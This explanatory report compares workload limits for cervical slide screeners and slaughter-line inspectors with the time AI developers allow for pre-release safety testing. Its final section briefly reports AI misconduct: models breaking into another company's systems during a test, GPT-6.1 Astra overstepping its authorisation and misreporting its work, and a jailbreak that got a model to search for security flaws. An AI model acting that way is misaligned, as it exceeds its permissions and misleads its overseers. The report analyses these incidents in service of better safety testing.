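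Experience does not seem to protect people from the effects of haste. Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts*, asked 19 pathologists and 37 students to identify cancerous blood cells in single images. The pathologists were better at telling the cells apart, but when the time allowed was cut from five seconds to one, both groups settled for less evidence in much the same way. Judging one blood cell is much simpler than searching a cervical slide.

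### Setting a personal limit from rechecks

The Indianapolis results also help explain why individual limits have had little effect. Bredt estimated in 2010 that laboratories set the limit at the full 100 slides a day for 95 to 99% of screeners, and the FDA complained in a notice that year that supervisors were not setting individual limits.

In a hypothetical laboratory, a screener calls 10,000 slides negative in six months, and a colleague rechecks 1,000 of them. At the error rates found in Indianapolis, the colleague would find about four misses if the screener had worked at a comfortable pace and about seven if the screener had hurried. That difference could easily arise by chance, so the supervisor would have little reason to lower the limit.

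These rechecks do not catch many errors for patients either. If a second reader rechecks a random 10% of negative slides and finds 30% of the misses among them, the laboratory catches only about 3% of its missed cases. The real share may be higher because laboratories must include some higher-risk patients in the rechecks.

### Did faster reading cancel the gain from automation?

Elsheikh and colleagues concluded that reading more than 100 slides a day cancels the gain in sensitivity (the share of abnormal slides a screener detects) from imaging. Their experiment cannot show this by itself, because it compared fast and slow reading only when screeners used the imaging machine and had no group reading without it.

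A review by Andrew Renshaw and colleagues, which Elsheikh summarised in 2015, is a better test because it covers studies that compared ThinPrep imaging with manual reading. Below 60 slides a day, workload made no difference to accuracy. From 60 to 103 slides, screeners consistently found more high-grade changes with imaging than with manual reading, but above 103 slides they did not. An Australian trial that Elsheikh and colleagues cite also found no significant gain over manual reading when screeners averaged 3.4 minutes a slide.

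The claim is therefore reasonable for the older imaging systems and for high-grade changes, although the studies compared different laboratories with different patients and staff. The studies do not show that fast reading with a machine is worse than careful reading without one. If the two are about equal, laboratories have used the machine's whole benefit to increase output, and women are no safer than before. The same choice between output and safety arises wherever a machine narrows what a person checks, including in the oversight of AI agents.

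### The profession's lower number

In September 2011 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 units a day, with at most seven hours of screening and compulsory breaks. It also recommended that they fully review at least 15% of slides, or twice the percentage they find abnormal, whichever is greater. If screeners fully review 20% of slides, 70 units equal 100 slides.

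The minimum share of full reviews is a useful addition because it counters the counting rule's incentive to skip them. The figure of 70 units has weaker support. Both experiments started below it and ended above it, but neither tested where accuracy began to fall. It is also an average for the laboratory, so one person can read 90 units if another reads 50. Other professional societies endorsed the recommendations, but the evidence came from a small group of researchers. Elsheikh chaired the task force, Renshaw was a member, and the two had written many of the key studies.

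Many laboratories were already working below the legal maximum. In a survey of 31 laboratories, none of the hospital laboratories averaged more than 100 slides per screener a day, and 88% of the others averaged no more than 120, counting each slide as one. But few large commercial laboratories took part. Roberson (2012), writing for the screeners' society, pointed out that the 100-slide rule dated from before automated screening and asked for enough flexibility to accommodate new technology.

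The CDC then timed 102 screeners and found that the median full review took close to 4.8 minutes, Gutierrez reports. This supports the arithmetic behind the limit, but about half of full reviews took longer. More importantly, the study measured how long screeners spend on a slide, which may differ from how long they need to read it accurately.

Gutierrez proposed giving each screener their own counting values, which the imaging system would update from that person's recent work. This would suit people who are naturally slow or fast. But if the values depended only on time, a screener who rushed would get lower values and could then read more slides. Gutierrez suggested keeping the values within a set range, which would limit this problem without removing it.

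### AI-based review and the same limit

In 2024 the FDA authorised the Genius Digital Diagnostics System, made by Hologic, which also makes the ThinPrep system. It photographs the entire slide, and a neural network selects the most relevant cells. The screener sees 30 of these in an on-screen gallery and can call up 30 more or move to any other part of the slide. The older systems required a full review at the microscope if the selected fields showed any abnormality, but with Genius the screener can diagnose an abnormal case on the screen and needs the glass slide only if uncertain.

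The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes Hologic's trial of 1,994 slides at four laboratories. The table shows how well teams of a screener and a pathologist identified high-grade changes or cancer. Specificity is the share of slides with neither that the teams placed in a lower category.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
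| Manual reading | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| ThinPrep Imaging System | 77.9% | 96.6% |
| Genius with AI | 81.5% | 94.8% |

The AI-based system, Genius, found more disease but also raised more false alarms, which can lead to unnecessary biopsies. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the teams read the same slides with each method and always used Genius last, although at least two weeks separated the rounds. Results also varied between laboratories, and at one, sensitivity for any abnormality fell from 93.2% with manual reading to 87.7% with Genius.

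The trial found almost no link between speed and accuracy. The median time per case ranged from 46 seconds for the fastest of 12 screeners to 148 seconds for the slowest, and differences in speed explained 0.3% of the variation in sensitivity. But the trial compared different people, and the faster screeners may have been more skilled. In the experiments with the older systems, researchers asked each participant to speed up, which is closer to what happens when a manager raises the workload.

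Conditions in the trial also differed from routine work. Between 31% and 39% of the slides were abnormal, far more than in ordinary screening. Birdsong warns that people may become worse at detecting abnormalities when these are rare, and HPV vaccination will make them rarer. The screeners did not work on the trial full time, so it provides little evidence about fatigue.

Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, used a more realistic mix of 1,500 consecutive cases from a large commercial laboratory. Average review time, including any pathologist time, fell from 138.0 seconds per case with the ThinPrep system to 70.1 with Genius. Reviewers agreed with the original diagnosis on 85.1% of abnormal cases with Genius and 75.9% with ThinPrep, a difference that could be due to chance (P = .126). On negative cases, they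 agreed less often with Genius (92.0%) than with ThinPrep (96.1%).

This is encouraging evidence that speed and detection can improve together, but only 87 cases were abnormal, four of them high-grade. Two of the eight authors worked for Hologic. The reviewers worked in a simulated setting without patients' clinical histories, which take time to read. Some of the extra false alarms may disappear as staff get used to the system.

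Each case read with Genius counts as 0.5, and a full review of the glass slide adds 1. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) gives the example of 180 cases read only on the screen and six read both ways, for a total of 99 units. The values are the same as for the older systems, but the limit is looser in practice because most abnormal cases no longer count as 1.5. A screener who fully reviewed 20% of slides could read 143 a day with the ThinPrep system. The same screener could read 200 with Genius, or 40% more, if no case needed the glass slide.

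The limit still prevents laboratories from using all the time saved to read more cases. It allows 25 Genius cases an hour, whereas the screeners in Murphy and colleagues' study averaged 64.8 seconds a case, or about 56 an hour. Hologic requires users to look at the whole gallery because the images are in no order of priority, and the current limit leaves time to do so. Before the limit is raised, a reasonable test would be to have the same screeners read ordinary patients' slides at increasing speeds for full days, with a second reading of every case.

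Some states set lower limits than the federal government. California's was 80 slides a day in 2010, and New York's is also 80 for cervical slides. A laboratory director in New York may let an experienced screener with documented accuracy read up to 96, but must notify the state. New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), a proposal from August, would raise the general limit to 100 and abolish this waiver, so a screener could read more than 80 slides without the director's special written approval and the laboratory would no longer have to notify the state. Laboratories would still have to base each screener's personal limit on measured performance and review it every six months, or every three months during the first year with a semi-automated device.

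## Slaughter line speeds and the time an inspector needs

American law requires government inspectors to examine the carcass of every chicken, turkey and pig that commercial plants slaughter. Carcasses move past the inspector on a line, so the line's speed determines how long each examination can last. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) limits that speed but for years has let some plants exceed the limit. In February 2026 it proposed raising the limits for poultry and abolishing the one for pork. Chicken plants with faster lines have not had significantly more Salmonella, but there is little evidence on how many defects a hurried inspector misses. Injuries to plant workers seem to depend more on staffing than on line speed.

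### A third of a second per chicken

Inspectors from the USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) stand beside the line and check each carcass for disease, contamination and other defects. The time they have depends on the speed of the line and on how many of them share the work:

seconds per bird = 60 × number of inspectors / birds per minute

The table applies this to the speeds and inspector numbers in FSIS's poultry proposal, *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026).

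| Line | Birds per minute | Inspectors on the line | Seconds per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, older system | 140 | 4 | 1.71 |
| Chicken, new system | 140 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Chicken, proposed limit | 175 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Turkey, new system | 55 | 1 | 1.09 |
| Turkey, proposed limit | 60 | 1 | 1.00 |

The number of inspectors has affected the time per chicken far more than line speed, which is the subject of the current dispute. Going from four inspectors to one cut that time by three-quarters, while going from 140 birds a minute to 175 would cut the remaining time by a fifth.

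The New Poultry Inspection System, which began in 2014, also changed the inspector's job. Under the older system, inspectors find defects themselves and tell plant employees what to trim or discard. Under the new one, plant employees sort, wash and trim the carcasses before the inspector sees them at the end of the line. Most of the birds that reach the inspector should therefore pass, and a quicker look may be enough. FSIS's *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2014) gave better use of the agency's resources as one reason for the change. The drawback is that the government's check on each bird now relies on sorting by the plant's own employees. By 2024, plants using the new system slaughtered 94% of the country's young chickens.

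Pigs move more slowly. At the limit of 1,106 an hour, one passes each point on the line every 3.3 seconds.

### How a third of chickens came to be exempt

FSIS began testing the new arrangement in 1997 at 20 chicken plants, five turkey plants and five pig plants. It concluded that one inspector could examine chickens effectively at up to 175 a minute, and in 2012 it proposed that speed as the limit. After public comments it settled on 140, the same speed as the fastest line with four inspectors under the older system. It said it wanted to see how plants new to the system coped, and it had not found that inspectors start to miss defects above 140.

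The 20 pilot plants received waivers to continue at up to 175 birds per minute. In 2017 the National Chicken Council, the industry's trade association, asked FSIS to let any plant run as fast as it could while maintaining "process control", meaning that its food safety system controls hazards. FSIS refused but opened its waivers to more plants. To qualify, a plant needed a year of operation under the new system, acceptable Salmonella results and no recent enforcement action. Plants with waivers had to test for Salmonella at least weekly and send FSIS the results.

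A plant that stops meeting these conditions can lose its waiver, which makes the waivers stricter than the Navy's general suspension of its deployment threshold. The regulation allows waivers only "for limited periods", to test new methods, but some of the pilot plants have had them since 2014. FSIS stopped taking applications in March 2020 because it had enough data to write a new rule, though existing waivers continued. In 2024, 44 plants with waivers produced 33% of young chickens.

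For pork, FSIS abolished the limit in 2019 at plants that joined a similar new system. The United Food and Commercial Workers union sued, and in March 2021 a federal court in Minnesota restored the limit because FSIS had invited comments on worker safety and then failed to consider them. The court did not rule on whether faster lines were dangerous. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System* (2026) says the court left the rest of the system in place, although the union had also challenged the system's reduction in inspectors. From 2022, six pork plants received trial waivers for speeds of 1,206 to 1,450 pigs an hour.

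### Salmonella and violations at faster plants

The main study of food safety covered 97 chicken plants under the new system from July 2018 to July 2019. Plants with speed waivers did not have significantly more Salmonella on their carcasses, or more violations of food safety and process control rules, than plants at normal speeds. FSIS reports similar results from its later monitoring of the faster plants.

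This is reasonable evidence that well-run plants can speed up without increasing contamination. It is weaker evidence about other plants, because a plant needed good Salmonella results and a clean recent record to get a waiver. If faster lines made contamination slightly worse, these plants might still have matched the average. Several of them also ran at 140 to 160 birds a minute, so the study tested 175 less thoroughly than one would expect from the number of waivers. The proposal would drop the conditions for a waiver and let every plant in the new system run at 175.

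The measures are also a poor guide to whether the inspector has enough time. Salmonella on a carcass is invisible, so its frequency mostly reflects the condition of the flock and the plant's hygiene. Violations depend partly on inspectors noticing them, so an inspector with less time might record fewer. A better test would be to re-examine birds that had passed inspection at different line speeds, just as laboratories recheck some of the cervical slides that a screener has called negative. FSIS inspectors away from the line already check samples of ten birds for faecal contamination and disease, and these checks could provide the data.

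The National Chicken Council's *NCC Submits Comments Supporting USDA Proposal to Increase Chicken Line Speeds* (2026) points out that Salmonella illnesses per million pounds of chicken eaten have fallen by 9.2% since 2017. The figure covers the whole industry, and most chickens still come from plants without waivers, so it doesn't show the effect of faster lines.

### The 2025 studies of plant workers

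Plant workers hang, cut and trim thousands of birds or pig parts in a shift. Repeating the same forceful movements can cause musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, tendons and nerves), such as carpal tunnel syndrome. The USDA paid a team from the University of California, San Francisco, to find out whether faster lines raise the risk.

Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study*, enrolled 1,047 workers at 11 chicken plants running at 140 to 175 birds a minute. They measured workers' hand activity and force, and 81% of those evaluated exceeded a recommended threshold for the two combined, which put them at high risk. Of the workers surveyed, 40% reported moderate or severe work-related pain in the past year, and 44% of those had not told a supervisor or the plant's nurse.

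The risk rose with the "piece rate", the number of birds or parts that one worker handles each minute, but was no higher at plants with faster lines. Faster plants had similar piece rates to slower ones, partly because they put more people on some jobs or ran those parts of the process more slowly. For example, four people sharing a line of 140 birds a minute handle 35 each. At 175 birds a minute, five people would also handle 35 each, but four would handle about 44.

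The poultry study compared different plants, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect of speed. Reported pain did not rise with the piece rate either, possibly because people in the most pain had already left or changed jobs. That finding does not fit well with the staffing explanation.

For pork, *Swine Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study* (Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger design, with 574 workers at the six trial plants and measurements at each plant over several days at 1,106 pigs an hour and several days at its faster speed. At the faster speeds, 46% of workers were at high risk. Speeding up significantly raised the risk at one plant, lowered it at another and made no clear difference at four. The plant where risk fell had the lowest piece rates in most areas, so it probably had more room to speed up.

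In the pork study, the odds of moderate or severe arm or hand pain were also 31% higher for every additional 100 pigs an hour in a plant's trial speed. Workers reported pain over the previous year, so this result compares different plants rather than the same plant at two speeds. The study covered only six plants, so other differences between them could explain the result.

### Who is responsible for the pace of work?

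FSIS concluded from the poultry study that limiting line speeds is not an effective way to reduce injuries. The study's lead scientists objected in public comments that their results "do not support the Proposed Rule", as The New Republic's *New Trump Rules Will Make Meat Processing a Lot Deadlier* reported. They oppose any increase in speed until plants have reduced the existing risk.

FSIS describes the finding on line speed correctly, but its conclusion goes too far. The plants in the study had adjusted their staffing, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Line speeds at poultry plants could surge under Trump, spurring safety concern* notes that the new rule would not require others to do so. FSIS counts extra labour among plants' expected costs, but a plant that could not find the workers, or preferred not to pay them, could speed up anyway. However, the study gives little reason to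 think that keeping the limit at 140 protects workers well, since most were at high risk at every speed. The limit applies where the inspector stands, and a plant can raise the pace of work elsewhere by removing a worker, without changing the line speed.

Injury records are also inconclusive. *Poultry slaughter establishment injury rates in the US* (California Department of Public Health, 2026), whose authors include three members of the San Francisco team, found higher injury rates at plants with waivers in every year from 2017 to 2023. The gap already existed in 2017, before most of these plants had permission to run faster, so speed cannot be the whole cause. In 2023, repetitive motion accounted for 104 of 595 injuries to production workers at plants with waivers (17%) and 76 of 921 at the others (8%). The department's summary gives 52.8% and 33.6%, but these are shares of overexertion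 injuries only. The National Chicken Council says the industry's overall injury rate has fallen by 90% since 1994, though official rates leave out the many workers who do not report their pain.

A limit on pieces per worker per minute would address the strain more directly. It would be a load limit, but for production workers rather than safety workers. FSIS now says it has no authority over plant workers' safety, which is the responsibility of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In 2015 OSHA turned down a petition for a standard on work speeds in meat and poultry plants, citing limited resources. FSIS also argues that, under a 2025 Supreme Court decision, it need not analyse effects it cannot regulate. If courts agree, the objection that led to the pork limit being restored in 2021 would no longer succeed.

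### The proposals of February 2026

For plants in the new inspection systems, FSIS proposed raising the maximum line speed from 140 to 175 chickens a minute and from 55 to 60 turkeys a minute, with no fixed limit for pigs. The evidence for the turkey limit is particularly thin. The current limit of 55 was the average maximum speed of the pilot plants, and FSIS now has data at 60 from only one plant, which it admits is limited. FSIS also asked whether it should abolish the chicken limit, noting that the Netherlands is the only EU country with a fixed national limit.

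The comment period closed on 20 April. The union estimated that more than 22,000 comments opposed the poultry rule and more than 20,000 opposed the pork rule, according to Mother Jones' *USDA plan to jack up line speeds at meatpacking plants* (2026). Neither rule appears to have become final by early September 2026. In July, the National Chicken Council's *OIRA Releases 2026 Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda* (2026) reported that FSIS was still working towards a final poultry rule. Major rules go to OIRA, a White House office, for review before publication, and neither rule was on its 8 September list, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026). The old limits and the waivers remain in force until FSIS finishes its rulemaking.

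### A fixed limit or an inspector's judgement

The inspector in charge of a plant can already order it to slow down. The proposals would specify that this power covers any point in the slaughter process. The inspector could use it when the plant loses process control, or when the birds' health or the way they hang makes a proper examination impossible in the time available. Chicken and turkey plants would also have a fixed speed limit, while pork plants in the new system would be subject only to the inspector's power.

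An inspector's judgement can allow for differences between carcasses, which a single fixed limit cannot. A sick flock may need a much slower line than 140 birds a minute, while a healthy, uniform one may be easy to inspect at a higher speed. However, a fixed limit requires the plant to justify going faster. Without one, an inspector has to recognise a problem while the line is running and then order the company to reduce its output. FSIS gives repeated positive Salmonella tests and repeated enforcement actions as examples of when an inspector would slow a chicken line. Both patterns take time to appear, and contaminated birds may have left the plant by then.

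It is unclear how often inspectors use their power to slow the line. USDA spokespeople cited it when Mother Jones and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked about the proposals, but the quoted replies gave no figures. A low count could mean either that plants have their processes under control or that inspectors are reluctant to act. Publishing each slowdown with its reason, alongside the results of the ten-bird checks, would help to distinguish the two.

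Staff losses make it riskier to rely on judgement alone. The New Lede's *USDA seeks higher slaughterhouse line speeds* reported that FSIS lost an estimated 9% of its workforce in 2025. That figure covers the whole agency, so the loss among inspectors may be larger or smaller. Because the law requires an inspection of every carcass, FSIS would probably fill the posts on the line first. That would leave fewer staff to check hygiene and test results elsewhere in the plant, and an inspector in charge needs their findings to justify slowing the line.

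A shortage of inspectors also gives FSIS its own reason to prefer faster lines. Inspecting 84,000 chickens at one post takes ten hours at 140 a minute and eight hours at 175. An inspector who slows the line may therefore lengthen a colleague's shift as well as cost the company money. A fixed speed limit does not depend on anyone being willing to slow the line.

The case for keeping a fixed limit is strongest for pork. The fastest speed FSIS approved in its recent trial was 1,450 pigs an hour, and the proposal would let plants exceed it without first showing that inspectors can keep up. FSIS could instead set a higher limit within the range it has tested, keep inspectors' power to slow the line, and raise the limit again only after checking what inspectors miss at the new speed.

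## AI releases and the time left for safety testing

AI developers test their most capable systems, called frontier models, for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before releasing them. Since 2025, evaluators have complained that their time for this work has shrunk from months or weeks to days. Their accounts are consistent, but there are few published figures to check them against. A voluntary European code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. A fixed minimum would protect some of the work, but it would not have prevented OpenAI's models from breaking into another company's systems during a test in July 2026.

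### From a trained model to a public release

OpenAI and its main rivals take broadly similar steps before releasing a model. Capability tests measure whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Alignment tests examine how the model behaves without supervision, including whether it stays within its instructions and reports its actions honestly. Outside evaluators repeat some of these tests and add their own.

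The developer also builds safeguards. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous answers. Testers then look for jailbreaks, ways of wording a request that get past the safeguards. Finally, the developer writes a safety report, often called a system card, and its leaders decide whether to release the model.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the published policies of 12 companies. Nine of the policies include conditions for holding back a release, usually when safeguards are not yet good enough for the model's abilities. The policies set limits on test results, not on time. For example, xAI accepts a model for release if it is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

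The table shows which parts of the work more people or computers can speed up.

| Step | What more staff or computing can speed up | What still takes calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Running thousands of test tasks at once | Designing new tests, and trials with human volunteers |
| Alignment tests | Repeating a scenario many times | Noticing behaviour that nobody thought to test for |
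| Outside evaluation | Running more tests in parallel | Setting up access and learning how the model behaves |
| Safeguards | Searching for jailbreaks | Fixing a weakness and then testing the fix |
| Safety report | Drafting separate chapters | Waiting for final results and resolving disagreements |

A simple formula separates the two kinds of work:

days needed = days of work that must happen in sequence + evaluator-days of work that can be shared / number of evaluators

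Suppose an evaluation has 10 days of sequential work and 100 evaluator-days of work that people can share. Five evaluators need 30 days, ten need 20, and twenty need 15. Adding more evaluators can never bring the total below 10 days. This calculation overstates the benefit of hiring, because new evaluators need training and experienced ones have to provide it.

Computing power is most useful for finding rare behaviour that evaluators already know how to recognise. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of test runs, the chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it occurs in 1.5% of runs, evaluators have a 95% chance of seeing it in 200 runs. If it occurs once in 10,000 runs, they need about 30,000 runs for the same chance, which a company can do quickly if it pays for enough computers. This assumes that the runs are independent and the model behaves in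 tests as it would in use.

Finding unknown problems is harder to speed up than testing for known ones. Testers who had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023 found some of its worrying abilities only after two months. Even unlimited computing power would not have helped them much before they knew what to look for.

### What testers say and what companies report

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) gives a matching account from eight OpenAI staff and outside testers. They contrasted six months of testing for GPT-4 with less than a week for o3, which was about to be released, and one called the change "reckless". They also said OpenAI sometimes tested a less advanced version than the one it released. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems,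 replied that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably overstates the loss, because evaluators had to invent many tests for GPT-4 that they could reuse on later models. But a reused test finds only the problems its designers had in mind, and o3 could do things GPT-4 could not.

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers said they had days instead of weeks to test models. Evaluators often shared a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage, so a tester with five days of access may have much less than five days of useful testing. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed the short windows and limited access to companies letting evaluators in voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he told Axios.

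David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches during three and a half years at OpenAI. He resigned before publishing an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that the company fails to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He objected particularly to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes him as saying this "guarantees periodic failures".

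Robinson's experience makes him a valuable witness to the pressure on people who write safety reports, but news accounts of the essay include no figures for how long each model spent in testing. Voice of Sikkim reports that he had hired a public relations firm, so he clearly wanted to persuade people, though this does not make his account wrong.

Release dates offer a rough check. Twelve launches in three and a half years is an average of one every three and a half months. Between 26 June and 29 September 2026, OpenAI had at least four launches covering seven models, or about one launch a month:

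- GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, in a limited preview from 26 June
- GPT-6 Astra, in September
- GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later in September
- GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September

This suggests that OpenAI's tempo has risen, but Robinson may not have overseen every launch during his time there. Several of these models were also smaller versions that may have needed less testing. More frequent launches do not necessarily mean less testing time for each model, because a company can test several at once.

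The most useful figures on test periods come from *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. It uses company documents and a survey to report the longest continuous period of access that any outside evaluator had before release. The table shows these figures alongside the testers' accounts.

| Model | Time for testing | In business days | Who reported it |
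|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6 months | About 130 | Testers |
| o3 | Less than a week | Fewer than 5 | Testers |
| GPT-5 | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 | 11–15 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Over 3 weeks, up to 5 | 16–25 | Google DeepMind |
| Grok 4 | Over 5 weeks | More than 25 | xAI |

The Institute also reports that the British government got access to an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before the model's release. The Institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

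The companies' figures and the testers' accounts may both be true. One evaluator could have had nearly three weeks with GPT-5, as OpenAI reports, while others had only a few days. The figures also don't include the time the companies' own staff spent on testing, which may have been longer.

The evidence here that testing time has shrunk is testimony, not independent measurement. The figures in weeks come from the companies and cover one model each, all from 2025, so they show no trend. Outside evaluators still probably have less time than they did with GPT-4, since people in different jobs have described the same change more than a year apart. It is much less certain how much this has weakened testing.

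Companies could settle part of the question with little effort by stating in their system cards when each evaluator got access, to which version of the model, and how many evaluator-days the work took. They could also publish the day of testing on which evaluators found each serious problem. If evaluators found nearly all of these problems in the first week, longer testing windows would add little, but if they were still finding them in the fourth week, a shorter window would probably miss some.

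### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Replying to Robinson, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." The company had just held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 but cancelled on 28 September after internal tests.

OpenAI scrapped the release of a model that was supposed to be better than GPT-6 Astra at long tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* called the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model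 on safety grounds. The previous week, OpenAI had said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks that involve outside tools.

The cancellation is good evidence that safety tests can stop a commercially important release at OpenAI. It also counts against the idea that competition always overrides safety, because the company gave up a product it had expected to launch within weeks, just before its annual developer conference.

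The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that OpenAI's testing takes long enough. The tests caught a model that had become worse in ways the company already measured. A model with a problem that takes two months to find would have passed, and the public would hear about it only later, if at all. OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol the day after it cancelled Astra. That may have been reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether Sol received the same care without knowing how long each model was tested.

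### Twenty business days in the European code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) comes closest to setting an official minimum testing time for general-purpose AI. It calls for companies to give evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most risks and methods. It also calls for "adequate staffing" without specifying a number, and sets no limit on how many models a company may release.

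GPT-5's outside evaluators had at most 15 business days, which would have been less than the code's example. The evaluator that had the longest with Grok 4 would have exceeded it, and the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro could have been more or less than the example. The example is a guideline, so falling short of it does not establish a violation. The code is voluntary and lets a company argue that less time was appropriate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

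The code gives no reason for choosing 20 days. It is a plausible round number like those in other industries, such as 100 slides a day. Before the code was final, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, objected that giving outside evaluators "sufficient time" and wide access went far beyond existing norms. It asked that the code also recognise tests done after release. The claim about norms was probably correct, but it is a poor argument against a minimum, because evaluators were complaining about those same norms.

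Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the code also requires a written framework before release, setting out what triggers an evaluation, which risks the company will consider and how it will reduce them. California's Senate Bill 53 similarly requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. The provisions that METR quotes require a developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic risks and uses outside evaluators, but let the developer decide how long to test and how many staff to use.

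Company policies follow the same pattern. METR identifies nine elements that many of the 12 policies share, including when and how often to test. The nine do not include how long a test must last, how many evaluators a company needs or how many models it may release. There is no common standard on these points, though an individual company's policy could still set such a rule, and companies revise these documents often.

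A company that adopted a minimum testing period could usually waive it. Under OpenAI's policy, an internal safety group advises on each release, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. In this respect the company is more like the Navy, which controls its own deployment limits, than like Boeing, which is under the FAA's control.

### Three releases or eight

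A minimum test window would require a company to give evaluators access to a model for a set time, such as 20 business days, before releasing it. This resembles the rule that a cervical screener must spend at least eight hours on 100 slides. Evaluators would have time to run slow trials and test a fix, and nobody could shorten the period to meet a launch date. A regulator could check compliance from a few dates.

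However, a testing window does not ensure that anyone has time to use it. Suppose a safety team has 400 evaluator-days in a quarter, and a full evaluation takes 120. The team can complete three evaluations, with 40 days left over. If the company makes eight releases that quarter and the team divides its time equally, each release gets 50 evaluator-days, or about 42% of the time a full evaluation requires.

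All eight releases could still comply with a 20-day window. A quarter has about 65 working days, so 400 evaluator-days is the work of about six people. With three releases, all six people can test each model in turn for 20 days. With eight, two or three models are in testing at once, so each has only about two and a half people for its 20 days.

A load limit that caps releases per safety team directly protects the time for testing. In the example, the six-person team could approve at most three releases a quarter. Eight full evaluations would take 960 evaluator-days, so the company would need about 15 people to make all eight releases.

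The ceiling alone does not guarantee calendar time. A company could put 60 people on a model for two days and reach 120 evaluator-days without leaving time to find an unexpected problem or test a fix. The window and the ceiling therefore work better together, much as limits on working hours and patient numbers do in hospitals.

Counting only a company's own staff would also miss a bottleneck outside the company. Several developers use the same few outside evaluators, so three of them could each stay within their own ceiling and still send models to METR in the same month.

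### When a release becomes a minor update

The obvious way to get around a ceiling is to relabel some releases so that they do not count. Suppose the company in the example still wants eight releases, and labels three of them new models and the other five minor updates. Full evaluations of the three new models use 360 evaluator-days, which leaves 40, or eight for each update. The company has kept to its ceiling of three, but each update has had only about 7% of a full evaluation.

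Some exemption is necessary. A company that corrects a spelling error in a model's instructions should not have to repeat a month of tests, and a rule that discouraged small safety fixes would do harm. But it is hard to decide which changes are small. An exemption based on version numbers could have covered GPT-6.1 Astra, which was numbered as a minor update. OpenAI expected it to be much better at working alone, and it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, described the planned release as a major improvement.

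The European code has a better test, which lets a company skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause serious harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference on brief tests of ability, apart from small gains that add no material risk. It must also have no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

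The code also guards against gradual drift through many small updates. A model released after the code was published can serve as the reference only if it went through the full assessment, so a company cannot compare each lightly tested update with the last one. But models released before the code can serve as references even if they never had that assessment.

The remaining weakness is that the developer applies the test. Brief tests may miss a change in honesty, and the code covers only differences that the company knows of or could reasonably foresee. A company could reduce this problem by having its evaluators, rather than its product team, decide which updates are minor. It could also fully evaluate a random sample of those updates, as laboratories do when they recheck negative slides. Counting each update toward the ceiling according to the work it needs, as the FDA does when it counts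 a slide as half a slide or one and a half, would remove the incentive to call an update minor.

### Opening access in steps

A third approach is to release a model to a small group first and widen access only after a review, much as the FAA has raised Boeing's production limit in steps. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes two releases in June 2026 that show the appeal of this approach.

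Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June. Three days later the US government barred foreigners from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let the model search for security flaws. Anthropic could not separate users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone and restored it on 1 July with better safeguards. The company called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did.

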